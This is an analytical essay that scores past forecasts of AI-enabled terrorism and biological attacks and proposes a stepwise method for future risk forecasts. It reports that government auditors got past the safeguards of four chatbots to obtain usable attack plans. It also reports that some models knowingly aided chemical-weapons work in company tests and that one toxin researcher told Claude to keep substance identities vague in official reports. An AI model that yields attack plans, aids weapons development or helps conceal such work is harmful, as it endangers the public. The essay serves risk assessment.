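In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would supply the knowledge missing from public sources, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026. The absence of an attack does not prove him wrong, because he gave no probability and his warning was about what people would be able to do.

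Anthropic has since concluded that its chief executive's prediction was at least partly right. One of the company's tests is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment, its Claude Mythos Preview model had probably crossed that threshold by spring 2026. The company still rated the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible", partly because it had added safeguards. Independent tests matter more, because Anthropic was judging a prediction by its own chief executive.

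British officials were more careful in October 2023, when they forecast that, up to 2025, terrorists' dependence on physical supply chains would impede the use of generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. This forecast looks right. The officials had asked which step was stopping attackers, and saw that a chatbot can supply instructions but not materials.

Other warnings are harder to score. Harrison Dupré's *UK Appointee Warns Rogue AIs Could Recruit Terrorists* quotes Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, as saying that "AI-enabled attacks are probably round the corner". Hall was right by January 2025 if asking a chatbot a question makes an attack "AI-enabled", but there is still no clear case of an attack that depended on AI. No event can contradict the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a group like Aum Shinrikyo "could" do far more damage with AI's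 help than the cult did.

*AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, an online post, gives late 2025 as the median forecast for when AI would be able to help novices acquire and use biological weapons. A median forecast implies a 50 per cent chance by that date, so its squared error is 0.25 whether or not AI had crossed the threshold by then.

### The expert survey on biological risk

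The most useful probabilities come from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute survey co-authored by Philip Tetlock. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with excellent records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if a language model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell back to about 0.4 per cent if governments also made companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and AI developers protected their models well.

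Most of the specialists thought no model would do so well on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025, within months of the survey, according to SecureBio, the non-profit that ran the test. This part of the forecast was too slow by at least five years. Britain's cyber agency made a similar mistake about hacking.

It is too early to score the risk estimates, because events so far are consistent with both 0.3 and 1.5 per cent a year. The chance of getting through two years without such an epidemic is 99.4 per cent if the lower estimate is right and 97 per cent if the higher one is.

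The specialists' answers are still useful because they show what the argument is about. They thought that this one advance would multiply the risk by five, and that ordinary precautions would remove most of the increase. Someone could reject the fivefold increase by arguing that a written test is a poor measure of laboratory skill. It is harder to accept the specialists' reasoning and keep using the 0.3 per cent figure, because the advance has happened and not all of the precautions are in place.

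### Nine predictions about the first major attack

In October 2026 Stephen Casper and colleagues published nine falsifiable predictions in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from laws on advanced AI.

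The nine predictions concern how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen, so none can be scored until one occurs. As of early December 2026, no such attack was known. Even if all nine proved correct, that would not show that the group had judged the probability of an attack correctly, because the predictions only cover how one would happen.

Casper described one of the group's expectations in an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). He thinks the attackers will probably have used either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a poorly safeguarded closed one, which people can reach only through its developer. Those two options cover nearly every possibility, especially since people could easily call any closed model "poorly safeguarded" once it has helped a terrorist. To make the prediction testable,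 the group would need to say in advance which companies' safeguards it considers poor and how likely each route is.

Scorers would also have to agree on how much AI must contribute to an attack for it to count, since it is unclear whether an attack would qualify if the attacker used a chatbot only to translate a chemistry article.

### What the biological trials found

The first trials found little evidence that language models helped participants. In January 2024 RAND reported on 15 teams that had planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some without. According to Longterm Wiki, the two groups' plans showed no statistically significant difference in viability. In the same month OpenAI published a trial in which people with its GPT-4 model gave slightly better answers than people with only the internet, but the difference could have been due to chance.

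Those results are now history, because the models are several generations old. The table sets them beside later ones.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | 15 teams | Plan an attack on paper | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Answer questions in writing | Slight improvement, not significant |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Small groups | Plan on paper how to acquire a weapon | Average score 63% with Claude Opus 4, 25% without |
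| Novice uplift study, published 2026 | Novices | Solve biology problems on a computer | About four times as accurate with models |
| Laboratory trial, summer 2025 | 153 novices | Do hands-on laboratory work | 5.2% finished the main tasks with models, 6.6% without |

In 2025, AI models began to help people greatly with tasks done on paper or on a screen. In the novice uplift study, beginners with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But hardly anyone in either group finished the laboratory tasks.

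This gap is what we would expect from Bleek's account of Aum, in which the cult's scientists lacked skills that people learn by practice. But the laboratory result is weaker than it looks. People with models did better on four of the five separate tasks. Across the tasks combined, their estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times that of people without them, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial therefore cannot rule out that the models more than doubled a beginner's chances. Newer models might also do better, since they no longer make some of the mistakes that held those novices back.

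Longterm Wiki also cites a RAND index of 57 AI tools that, unlike chatbots, are built specifically for biologists. The index put 13 of them in its highest category, "Red", meaning that they required action. Such tools mostly help people who already know the science, so a trial with novices would miss much of their effect.

An attacker also needs a model that will comply. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons "in small ways" in some of the company's own tests, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). These were test findings, not cases of real use.

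### The auditors' test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, ran a test closer to what an ordinary terrorist might try. In spring 2026, its staff posed as users of the four most popular chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They asked two of them about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two about an attack on the electricity grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each chatbot produced information usable in an attack, including specific targets, in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing, but the auditors got past all of them.

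The finding is good evidence that this misuse is possible and that safeguards on leading commercial products did not reliably prevent it. The auditors checked the chatbots' plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Similar weaknesses seem to be common. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a safety test run by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism.

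The test does not show how much the chatbots would add to a terrorist's capability, because the auditors did not ask a second group to make plans without AI. People planned bombings and substation attacks long before chatbots existed. No one carried out the plans from the test, and the experts validated only the parts they could check safely. A plan that looks sound to an expert may still fail if the person carrying it out is frightened, careless or under surveillance.

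The auditors also chose conventional attacks, so their result is not direct evidence about biological or chemical weapons. They tested each chatbot on only one of the two scenarios, so the result doesn't support ranking the four companies. Repeating the test with people of different skill levels, some without AI, would make it an uplift trial.

The choice of scenarios was still sensible. An article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire terrorism experts. The known cases of attackers using AI support this advice.

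### Attackers who used AI

The table covers four attacks since the start of 2025, including the Las Vegas explosion described earlier.

| Attack | Known use of AI | Did AI change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, January 2025: a driver killed 14 people | Wore AI-enabled glasses while preparing | Almost certainly not |
| Las Vegas, January 2025: an explosion injured seven | Asked ChatGPT about explosives | No evidence that it did |
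| Palm Springs, May 2025: a bomb at a fertility clinic killed the bomber and injured four | Asked an AI chat program about explosives | Possibly, but unproven |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026: an attacker shot eight people dead | Described gun violence to ChatGPT | No evidence that it did |

MEMRI, a group that monitors extremist media, included the New Orleans case in a survey of terrorists' use of AI, according to the partisan news site United with Israel. The attacker used the glasses to film the street, which any small camera could have done, so counting this as an AI-enabled attack would make the category almost meaningless.

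The FBI found that the Palm Springs bomber had used an AI chatbot for help with explosives. But he also had an accomplice who, prosecutors said, supplied materials, and who could well have mattered more than the chatbot.

In the Canadian case, OpenAI had closed the attacker's account about eight months before the shooting but did not tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. AI apparently gave the attacker no important help, but the attacker's messages were evidence of possible intent. That evidence was weak, because many people who write about shootings never hurt anyone.

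Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, is the strongest known example of organised use. Juelich interviewed former members in summer 2025 and early 2026 for *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). They told her that the group had started using AI years earlier, and she concludes that it now uses AI in combat as well as in daily operations. Juelich, who also worked on the nine predictions, thinks AI has made the group more lethal.

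The members she interviewed could describe what happened after they closed the chat window, which a company's logs don't record. But former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and Boko Haram killed thousands of people before it had chatbots. To show that AI raised the death toll, researchers would need to compare similar attacks with and without it. Many sources can also repeat the same testimony. *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, states that terrorists are "increasingly" using language models for weapons and attack planning, citing a news story about Boko Haram.

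### The biological cases in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of biological research that the company considered risky. All of the researchers were working scientists, and several had links to state programmes.

| Subject | What Claude contributed | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Nothing at first, because a filter blocked the requests; later, editing | Probably small |
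| Bird flu in mammals | Help with study design and data, from older and weaker models | Limited, by the company's estimate |
| Poxviruses | A complete grant application in about an hour | Saved writing time |
| Animal venoms | Help building a collection of molecules and a system for designing new ones | Real help; harm unproven |
| Toxins | Help redesigning toxins and writing progress reports | Real help; harm unproven |

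None of these cases is known to have led to a weapon or an injury. Anthropic wrote that it was not claiming the scientists intended harm, because the same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times it was "an incredibly nuanced situation", which is less definite than the article's headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

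Some signs worried the company. One project was to take place at a military institute, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in official reports. That instruction is evidence of secrecy, but a scientist might be secretive because of a patent, a rival or a defence contract. Investigators separately checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

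In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity expert David Stiefel sensibly advises readers neither to dismiss the report's findings nor to overreact to them. But he also takes comfort that Anthropic disrupted every case it described, which excludes any cases it missed. The people behind the chikungunya case were also back on the service within days of losing their accounts.

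The five cases are better evidence about governments than about terrorists. They show that scientists in state programmes are willing to break the rules to use American models for research that could be dangerous. A state with laboratories and trained virologists needs AI much less than a lone attacker does, but can make better use of it.

### Rockets and drones

The purpose is clearer in the same report's six weapons cases. In four, people used Claude to write design documents or software for weapons, and in the other two they used it to buy restricted goods or collect intelligence. Three cases came from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen.

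The Yemeni group, which was working on missiles, went furthest. It used several copies of Claude in place of a team of software engineers. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service. A small Russian team built software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets on their own, and tested the software in simulation and on real circuit boards.

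AI clearly changed how much skilled labour the groups in these projects needed, but it is not known to have changed the result of any attack. Most of the people involved already had expertise and hardware, so the cases provide little evidence about beginners. They do show that some people intend to build lethal weapons with AI, and that at least one armed group has got as far as a launch.

### Two readings of a short record

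One possible explanation for the thin record is that such attacks are hard to carry out and few people want to attempt them. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, argues that many of the feared uses of AI are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. The four attacks in the table fit this pattern, since the attackers used a vehicle, guns and explosives as weapons. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, likewise expects AI to help terrorists gradually with propaganda, recruitment and planning rather than suddenly transform terrorism.

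The stronger part of this argument is that few people want to carry out such attacks. By one estimate, up to 30,000 researchers already have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus, and none of them is known to have started an epidemic on purpose. But the FBI did conclude that a US Army scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

Sceptics also point out that alarm about one threat can distract from another. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that frightening stories about technology distracted Americans from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that the House Intelligence Committee's August 2026 warning of "Black Swan" AI risks repeats the mistake. The Combating Terrorism Center's account is somewhat different: officials discounted CIA warnings about al-Qaeda because they were preoccupied with states such as Iraq. On either account, the September 2001 attacks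 count against relying on the past record, because terrorists had never before killed so many people in one day.

Models that help beginners substantially have existed for perhaps two years, plots can take longer to prepare, and each new model changes what we can infer from previous years. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that forecasters facing this problem write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, then have experienced people estimate the probability and losses for each. This at least makes them consider events with no precedent, although a vivid story can also make an unlikely event seem probable.

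Both sides can accept the same facts, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one person in a million would start an epidemic if able to. Among 30,000 capable people, the expected number of attackers is 0.03. If AI made 3 million people capable, the expected number would be 3, even if the wish to attack stayed just as rare. Supporters of the first reading doubt that AI can make anything like 3 million people capable, because most would still lack the materials and practical skill. Researchers can test this claim about capability.

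Broekaret and Clarke, who study the Islamic State, reject both panic and complacency, and say AI is especially useful to scattered followers who plan attacks on their own. The first reading better fits conventional attacks up to 2026, because the attackers used AI for things they could have done in other ways. For biological attacks, the evidence supports neither reading strongly. There have been few attempts, which favours the first reading, but the speed at which models passed the experts' threshold favours the second.

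Another quiet year would not do much to settle the matter. The following evidence would do more.

| Evidence | Favours practical barriers and scarce intent | Favours rising danger |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trials with the newest models | Novices still fail at hands-on work | Many more novices finish |
| Failed or foiled plots | Plotters had AI's instructions but could not get materials or make them work | AI solved the problem that had stopped them |
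| Open-weight models with strong biological skills | Years pass with no serious attempts | Serious attempts follow their release |
| Company and police records | Hostile requests stay rare and lead nowhere | More people go from asking questions to buying equipment |

The laboratory trial is the only one of these that researchers can arrange themselves, and they could use harmless organisms. The 2025 trial took one summer. Repeating it with a 2026 model would show whether the practical barrier that reassured people then still exists.

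## How should the next forecast of AI misuse be made?

A new laboratory trial could show how many novices are able to do dangerous work with AI's help, but it would not give the chance of an attack. The forecaster also has to estimate how many people want to attack, how many of them will try and how often they will succeed. If each figure is estimated separately, critics can see which one they disagree with, and the forecaster can change one figure when a better AI model comes out instead of starting again.

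### The procedure

1. Define the event, with a place, a deadline, a threshold of harm and a rule for how much AI must contribute.
2. Find a base rate for the same kind of event, or the nearest kind with a record.
3. Estimate how many people or groups want to cause the harm.
4. Estimate what share of them try in a year and, if some try repeatedly, how often.
5. Estimate what share of those who try are able to do it.
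6. Estimate what share of the able ones succeed against present defences.
7. Adjust whichever of these figures AI is likely to change before the deadline.
8. Adjust them again for new defences and for the way attackers will respond.
9. Multiply the figures, compare the result with the base rate, and state a probability and a range.
10. Set a date for scoring, and list the developments that would require a new estimate before then.

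Steps 3 to 6 replace the rough scores in Singer's formula with quantities that somebody could in principle count. Forecasters can check their estimates of these quantities against the base rate. If the estimates imply 4,000 frauds a year and the police recorded 400, either victims report only one fraud in ten or at least one estimate is wrong.

A forecaster who starts from a recent base rate can count AI's effect twice. Fraud figures for 2026, for example, already include any help fraudsters got from AI that year, so the forecaster should add only the effect of further improvements in AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by first estimating the harm from each kind of cyberattack with little or no AI. They then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance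 of success and the damage. In seven of their nine scenarios, the AI available at the time increased the expected harm, and no single factor explained the increase in all seven. They published their exact numbers so that experts could see where they disagree, and they advise against basing decisions on them.

### Two worked scenarios

All the numbers in this table are invented. The ranges show how unsure the forecaster is about each figure.

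| | Common crime | Range | Rare attack | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who want to do it | 100,000 | 50,000–200,000 | 50 | 10–250 |
| Share who try each year | 10% | 5–20% | 10% | 5–20% |
| Share of those who are able | 80% | 70–90% | 1% | 0.1–10% |
| Share of the able who succeed | 50% | 40–60% | 20% | 10–40% |
| **Events a year** | **4,000** | **1,400–10,700** | **0.01** | **0.0005–0.2** |

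The central figures come from simple multiplication:

- Common crime: 100,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 4,000 events a year
- Rare attack: 50 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.01 events a year

For the common crime, it is useful to forecast the number of events, since at least one is practically certain, but for the rare attack it is useful to forecast the chance of at least one. If attacks happen independently and the expected number is 0.01, that chance is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1 per cent. If AI raises the share able to carry out the attack from 1 to 5 per cent, the expected number rises to 0.05 and the chance to about 4.9 per cent.

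Doubling any one figure doubles the expected number of events, so the figures that could change most matter most. Most people who attempt the common crime are already able to commit it, so making all of them able would add only 1,000 events. A tool convenient enough to double the number of people who try would add 4,000. For this crime, a forecaster should therefore concentrate on how many people are tempted and how often they try. For the rare attack, the able share could in theory rise a hundredfold, while the success share could rise only fivefold.

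The ranges can change the forecast as well as its precision. Multiplying all the lowest figures for the common crime gives 700 events and multiplying all the highest gives 21,600, but all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a more realistic range by drawing a random value for each input, multiplying the values and repeating this thousands of times. The bottom row of the table shows where 90 per cent of the results would fall if each input had a 90 per cent chance of lying in its range and the inputs varied independently.

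For the rare attack, that row implies a yearly chance of between 0.05 and 18 per cent. About 60 per cent of the uncertainty comes from the share of would-be attackers who are capable, and another 30 per cent from the number of would-be attackers. The central figures give a chance of about 1 per cent, but the average across all the draws is about 4 per cent because a few draws with many capable attackers pull it up. A forecaster who is this unsure should state the average.

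Real experts also find some inputs harder to estimate than others. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate how AI affects one kind of attack, discuss their differences and estimate again. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and attempts, which depend heavily on intent, than about the chance of success.

### When the factors depend on each other

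Forecasters can multiply the factors if they estimate each share among the people who remain after the previous step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the product is then exact under the rules of probability, even if the factors influence each other. This answers critics who object that the factors can't be treated as unrelated, because people who want a weapon look for the means to make one.

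Suppose one person in 100,000 in the general population has the skills for the rare attack. Applying that share to 50 would-be attackers gives almost no chance that any of them could carry it out. But some of the 50 may have studied for years or recruited a specialist, so the share among them might be one in 100, a thousand times higher. It could also be lower than one in 100,000, if the training that gives people the skills also tends to screen out those who would misuse them.

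An attacker may also have several ways to become capable of an attack. If they have a 1 per cent chance of mastering the work alone and a separate 2 per cent chance of finding an expert accomplice, the chance of managing at least one is about 3 per cent. A forecaster who considered only what a chatbot could teach a lone novice would miss most of that chance.

Even with conditional estimates, the inputs can rise together. A single new model could attract more would-be attackers, make more of them capable of an attack and help more of the capable ones succeed. If it doubled all three figures, the expected number of rare attacks would rise eightfold, to 0.08 a year. A simulation that draws each input independently would underestimate the chance of this, so it is better to simulate slow and fast AI progress separately and weight the results.

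### Cox's critique of multiplied risk scores

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the formula that US officials used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. He objected that it does not adjust for correlations between the three terms, that the resulting risks cannot be added together, and that a list of scores does not show how best to spend a defence budget. He also found the numbers subjective and ambiguous.

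An invented example shows how a correlation can reverse a ranking. Guards protect site A half the time. An attack always fails when they are present and always succeeds when they are away, so the site's average vulnerability is 50 per cent. If the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, the formula gives a 10 per cent chance of a successful one. Site B has a 30 per cent chance of an attack and a constant vulnerability of 40 per cent, which gives 12 per cent, so it seems to be in more danger. But if attackers watch site A and strike only when the guards are away, every attack there succeeds, and the true chance of a successful attack is 20 per cent, higher than at site B.

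Using the chance of success *given that an attack occurs* would correct this error only if the analyst knows how attackers choose when to attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, stress that an attacker who waits for a good opportunity will succeed more often than an impatient one. They also show that a forecast can make itself wrong if the attacker knows it. Suppose officials rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because officials may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He chooses the middle one, so the attacks officials ranked most likely don't happen.

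In another of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has 60 per cent. A defender who expects him to choose B might spend the whole budget stopping B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40 per cent chance that he will learn it won't and switch to A. In their calculation, protecting only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget between A and B saves 576,000.

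AI models can help attackers study their targets. If the attacker could research both plans thoroughly, he would attack only when one was sure to work. On Brown and Cox's figures, the chance of an attack would then fall from 100 to 72 per cent, but the chance of a *successful* attack would rise from 60 to 72 per cent. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to infer from fewer attempts that the danger had fallen.

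Barry Ezell, a defender of the official approach, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the attacker has. That is a good argument against precise forecasts of which target a small group will choose. But they went too far in saying that experts' forecasts of such adversaries' behaviour tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. The Canadian analysts did far better than that over short periods.

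The critique applies less to forecasts of common crime. Thousands of fraudsters will not read the forecast, and if some switch from one bank to another, the national total may hardly change. Forecasting the chance of a rare attack anywhere is safer than ranking the targets. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders who don't know what an attacker knows should list the plausible possibilities and choose the defence with the least bad worst case. Cox also recommends models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence before choosing one.

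### What can be inferred from no past events?

If an attack has never happened, its rate is probably not very high, but it need not be close to zero. If the expected number of attacks in a period is three, there is still a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Dividing three by the number of years without an attack therefore gives a rough upper limit on the yearly rate. Thirty years without an attack make a rate above one per decade unlikely. Two years without one make only rates above 1.5 a year unlikely, and hardly anyone had proposed a rate that high for a mass-casualty attack.

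The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same. Thirty years without an attack before capable AI existed are weak evidence about the next two years, so a forecaster may have only a very short relevant record. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the two rates in the rare attack scenario, 0.01 and 0.05 a year, are equally likely. After two years without an attack, the observer would be only 52 per cent sure of the lower rate, and it would take about 75 such years to become 95 per cent sure.

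Failed attempts are more informative than an absence of attempts. If police know of 20 serious attempts and none succeeded, the success rate is unlikely to be above about 14 per cent, provided that the 20 are typical. If nobody has tried, the record is no guide to what would happen if somebody did.

A clean record may also result from precautions that could fail. No proxy war during the Cold War grew into a war between the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, attribute this to successful, and sometimes barely successful, management of a risk that was high throughout. Similarly, the absence of AI-assisted epidemics may be partly due to safeguards on commercial models, and would be less reassuring if equally capable models became free to download.

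*Dark Speculation* calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". The American government has already required insurers to look beyond past experience by estimating their losses from a hypothetical radioactive bomb in Atlanta, described down to the street corner and the wind speed. The paper recommends that the people who invent such scenarios for AI work independently of those who estimate the probabilities.

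### Fuller models

A Bayesian network is a diagram of connected factors, with probabilities that show how each one affects the next. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a model with strong biological skills will be free to download next year. The yearly chance of the rare attack is 4.9 per cent with such a model available and 1 per cent without one. The overall chance is 0.40 × 4.9 + 0.60 × 1, or about 2.6 per cent. If such a model is released, the forecast rises to 4.9 per cent.

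Forecasters can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If an attack happened and investigators did not yet know which tools the attacker used, the chance that such a model was available would rise from 40 to about 77 per cent. Adding a link from the model's release to the number of people who try would let both figures rise together, accounting for the dependence that simple multiplication misses.

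*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such networks to help decide when an AI model makes hacking too dangerous. Its phishing example includes how credible the messages are, who sends them, how many the defences catch and how quickly defenders adapt. An analyst can change one factor at a time to see which affects the result most.

An analyst can combine expert opinion with data in the networks by treating the opinion as a number of imaginary cases. Suppose an expert thinks 10 per cent of attacks succeed, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 20 cases, two of them successes. If 30 of the next 80 real attacks succeed, the estimate becomes 32 out of 100, or 32 per cent. As real cases accumulate, the expert's opinion counts for less.

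Jackson and colleagues argue that a network can represent a disaster that has never happened, and cite the use of networks for ship collisions and chemical accidents. But the network still needs probabilities, and if these are guesses, a detailed diagram may look more reliable than it is. They acknowledge that data on AI-enabled hacking are scarce, that security companies may overstate threats to sell products, and that someone has to keep revising the diagram itself. One test they suggest is to give the network only the information available before a known attack, such as the 2025 extortion campaign, and check whether it would have predicted the attack.

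Kempkey and colleagues use a much simpler model to ask how wars that do not directly involve two great powers could make catastrophic terrorism worse:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

In these terms, the rare attack has five attempts a year and a success rate of 0.2 per cent. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, the expected harm is 5 × 0.002 × 1,000, or 10 deaths a year. This model is easier to check than the longer procedure because investigators can record attempts but can't count how many people want to attack. However, it combines ability and success in one figure, so it doesn't show which of them AI has changed.

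Kempkey and colleagues use the British probability yardstick to judge whether each factor will rise, rather than estimating numbers. They think it likely that AI help with planning will increase both attempts and successes, but see only a realistic possibility that it will make attacks more severe, since physical obstacles remain. They are least confident in their judgement about AI helping separate armed groups to coordinate, which has no precedent. They warn that "likely" describes the direction of a change and not its size, so a likely increase could still be tiny.

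### Who should make the forecast?

AI systems now forecast some events about as well as the best people. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use AI models to research questions and estimate probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals in each season, where zero means the teams did equally well.

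| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94 per cent of the time. This does not prove that they were equal, and Metaculus made the same point about the spring result. That result was based on 99 questions and was compatible with anything from a professional lead of about 5 points to a bot lead of about 2. In the summer, individual professionals took the top four places.

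The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another test, although its human forecasts date from 2024 and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes such claims and says AI has not matched the company's forecasters in its client work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that tournament questions are short-term. Typical Metaculus questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by March. Nobody has shown that bots or people can forecast rare attacks years ahead.

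AI systems may also be weaker at the hardest parts of a misuse forecast. Murray and colleagues had language models play the part of cybersecurity experts. The models' estimates of the chance of success were close to the human experts', but their estimates of increases in quantities such as the number of attackers were often much smaller. The models' estimates also had less uncertainty. Nobody knows the true figures, so the humans may have been the ones who were wrong. Still, a forecaster who relied only on the models would probably get lower and narrower estimates than one who asked human experts.

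The next forecast should use both people and bots. Specialists in crime, terrorism and the technology should define the event and the steps that lead to it. Several good bots and several people, including some without a professional interest in the threat, should then estimate each figure independently before anyone averages the answers. Adding more bots does not always help. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. The main advantage of bots is that they can repeat a forecast every week, which few experts would have time to do.

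### When to revise

Frequent revision matters because a forecast about AI can go out of date within months, as Britain's forecasts of hacking did. Forecasters should decide beforehand which developments would change which figures. Otherwise they may explain away an unwelcome result or overreact to an alarming headline. For the rare attack, an invented list might look like this:

| Development | Change | New yearly chance |
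|---|---|---|
| Many novices finish hands-on work in a trial of a new model | Able share rises from 1% to 5% | 4.9% |
| Police find twice as many people who want to attack | Number rises from 50 to 100 | 2.0% |
| Suppliers start checking every order for dangerous materials | Success share falls from 20% to 5% | 0.25% |
| Novices finish the trial and suppliers check every order | Able share rises and success share falls | 1.2% |

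Benchmarks can give an earlier signal than trials because researchers can run them on the day a model comes out. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asks experts to judge in advance what a given score would mean for an attacker's chance of completing one step of a cyberattack. Murray and colleagues extend this approach to the other factors. The method stops working once models can solve every task in the benchmark, because further progress no longer changes the score. Forecasters need to replace a benchmark before that happens.

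Rodriguez and colleagues suggest tracking the cost of attacks the way inflation is tracked by statisticians, who price the same basket of goods each month and occasionally update its contents. Researchers could estimate what a fixed set of attacks would cost with each new model, and add new kinds of attack as criminals adopt them. A sharp fall in the cost of a step that had been stopping attackers would be a reason to revise the forecast at once. Otherwise, it makes sense to review the figures whenever a leading company releases a major model, and at least every three months.

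Revisions make scoring slightly harder, because a forecaster who changes a probability the day before the deadline should not get full credit for the final number. One solution is to score the forecast that stood on each day and average the scores. If a forecaster gives an event a 30 per cent chance for six months and an 80 per cent chance for the next six, and it happens at the end of the year, the squared errors are 0.49 and 0.04, and the average is 0.265.

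For the rare attack, even this will show very little. Forecasters can instead make scorable predictions about the inputs, such as what share of novices will finish the next laboratory trial, how many serious plots the police will uncover in a year, or when a model that anyone can download will match today's best model on a particular test. These predictions could be scored within months or a few years, and a forecaster who kept getting them wrong would have good reason to doubt the 1 per cent as well.
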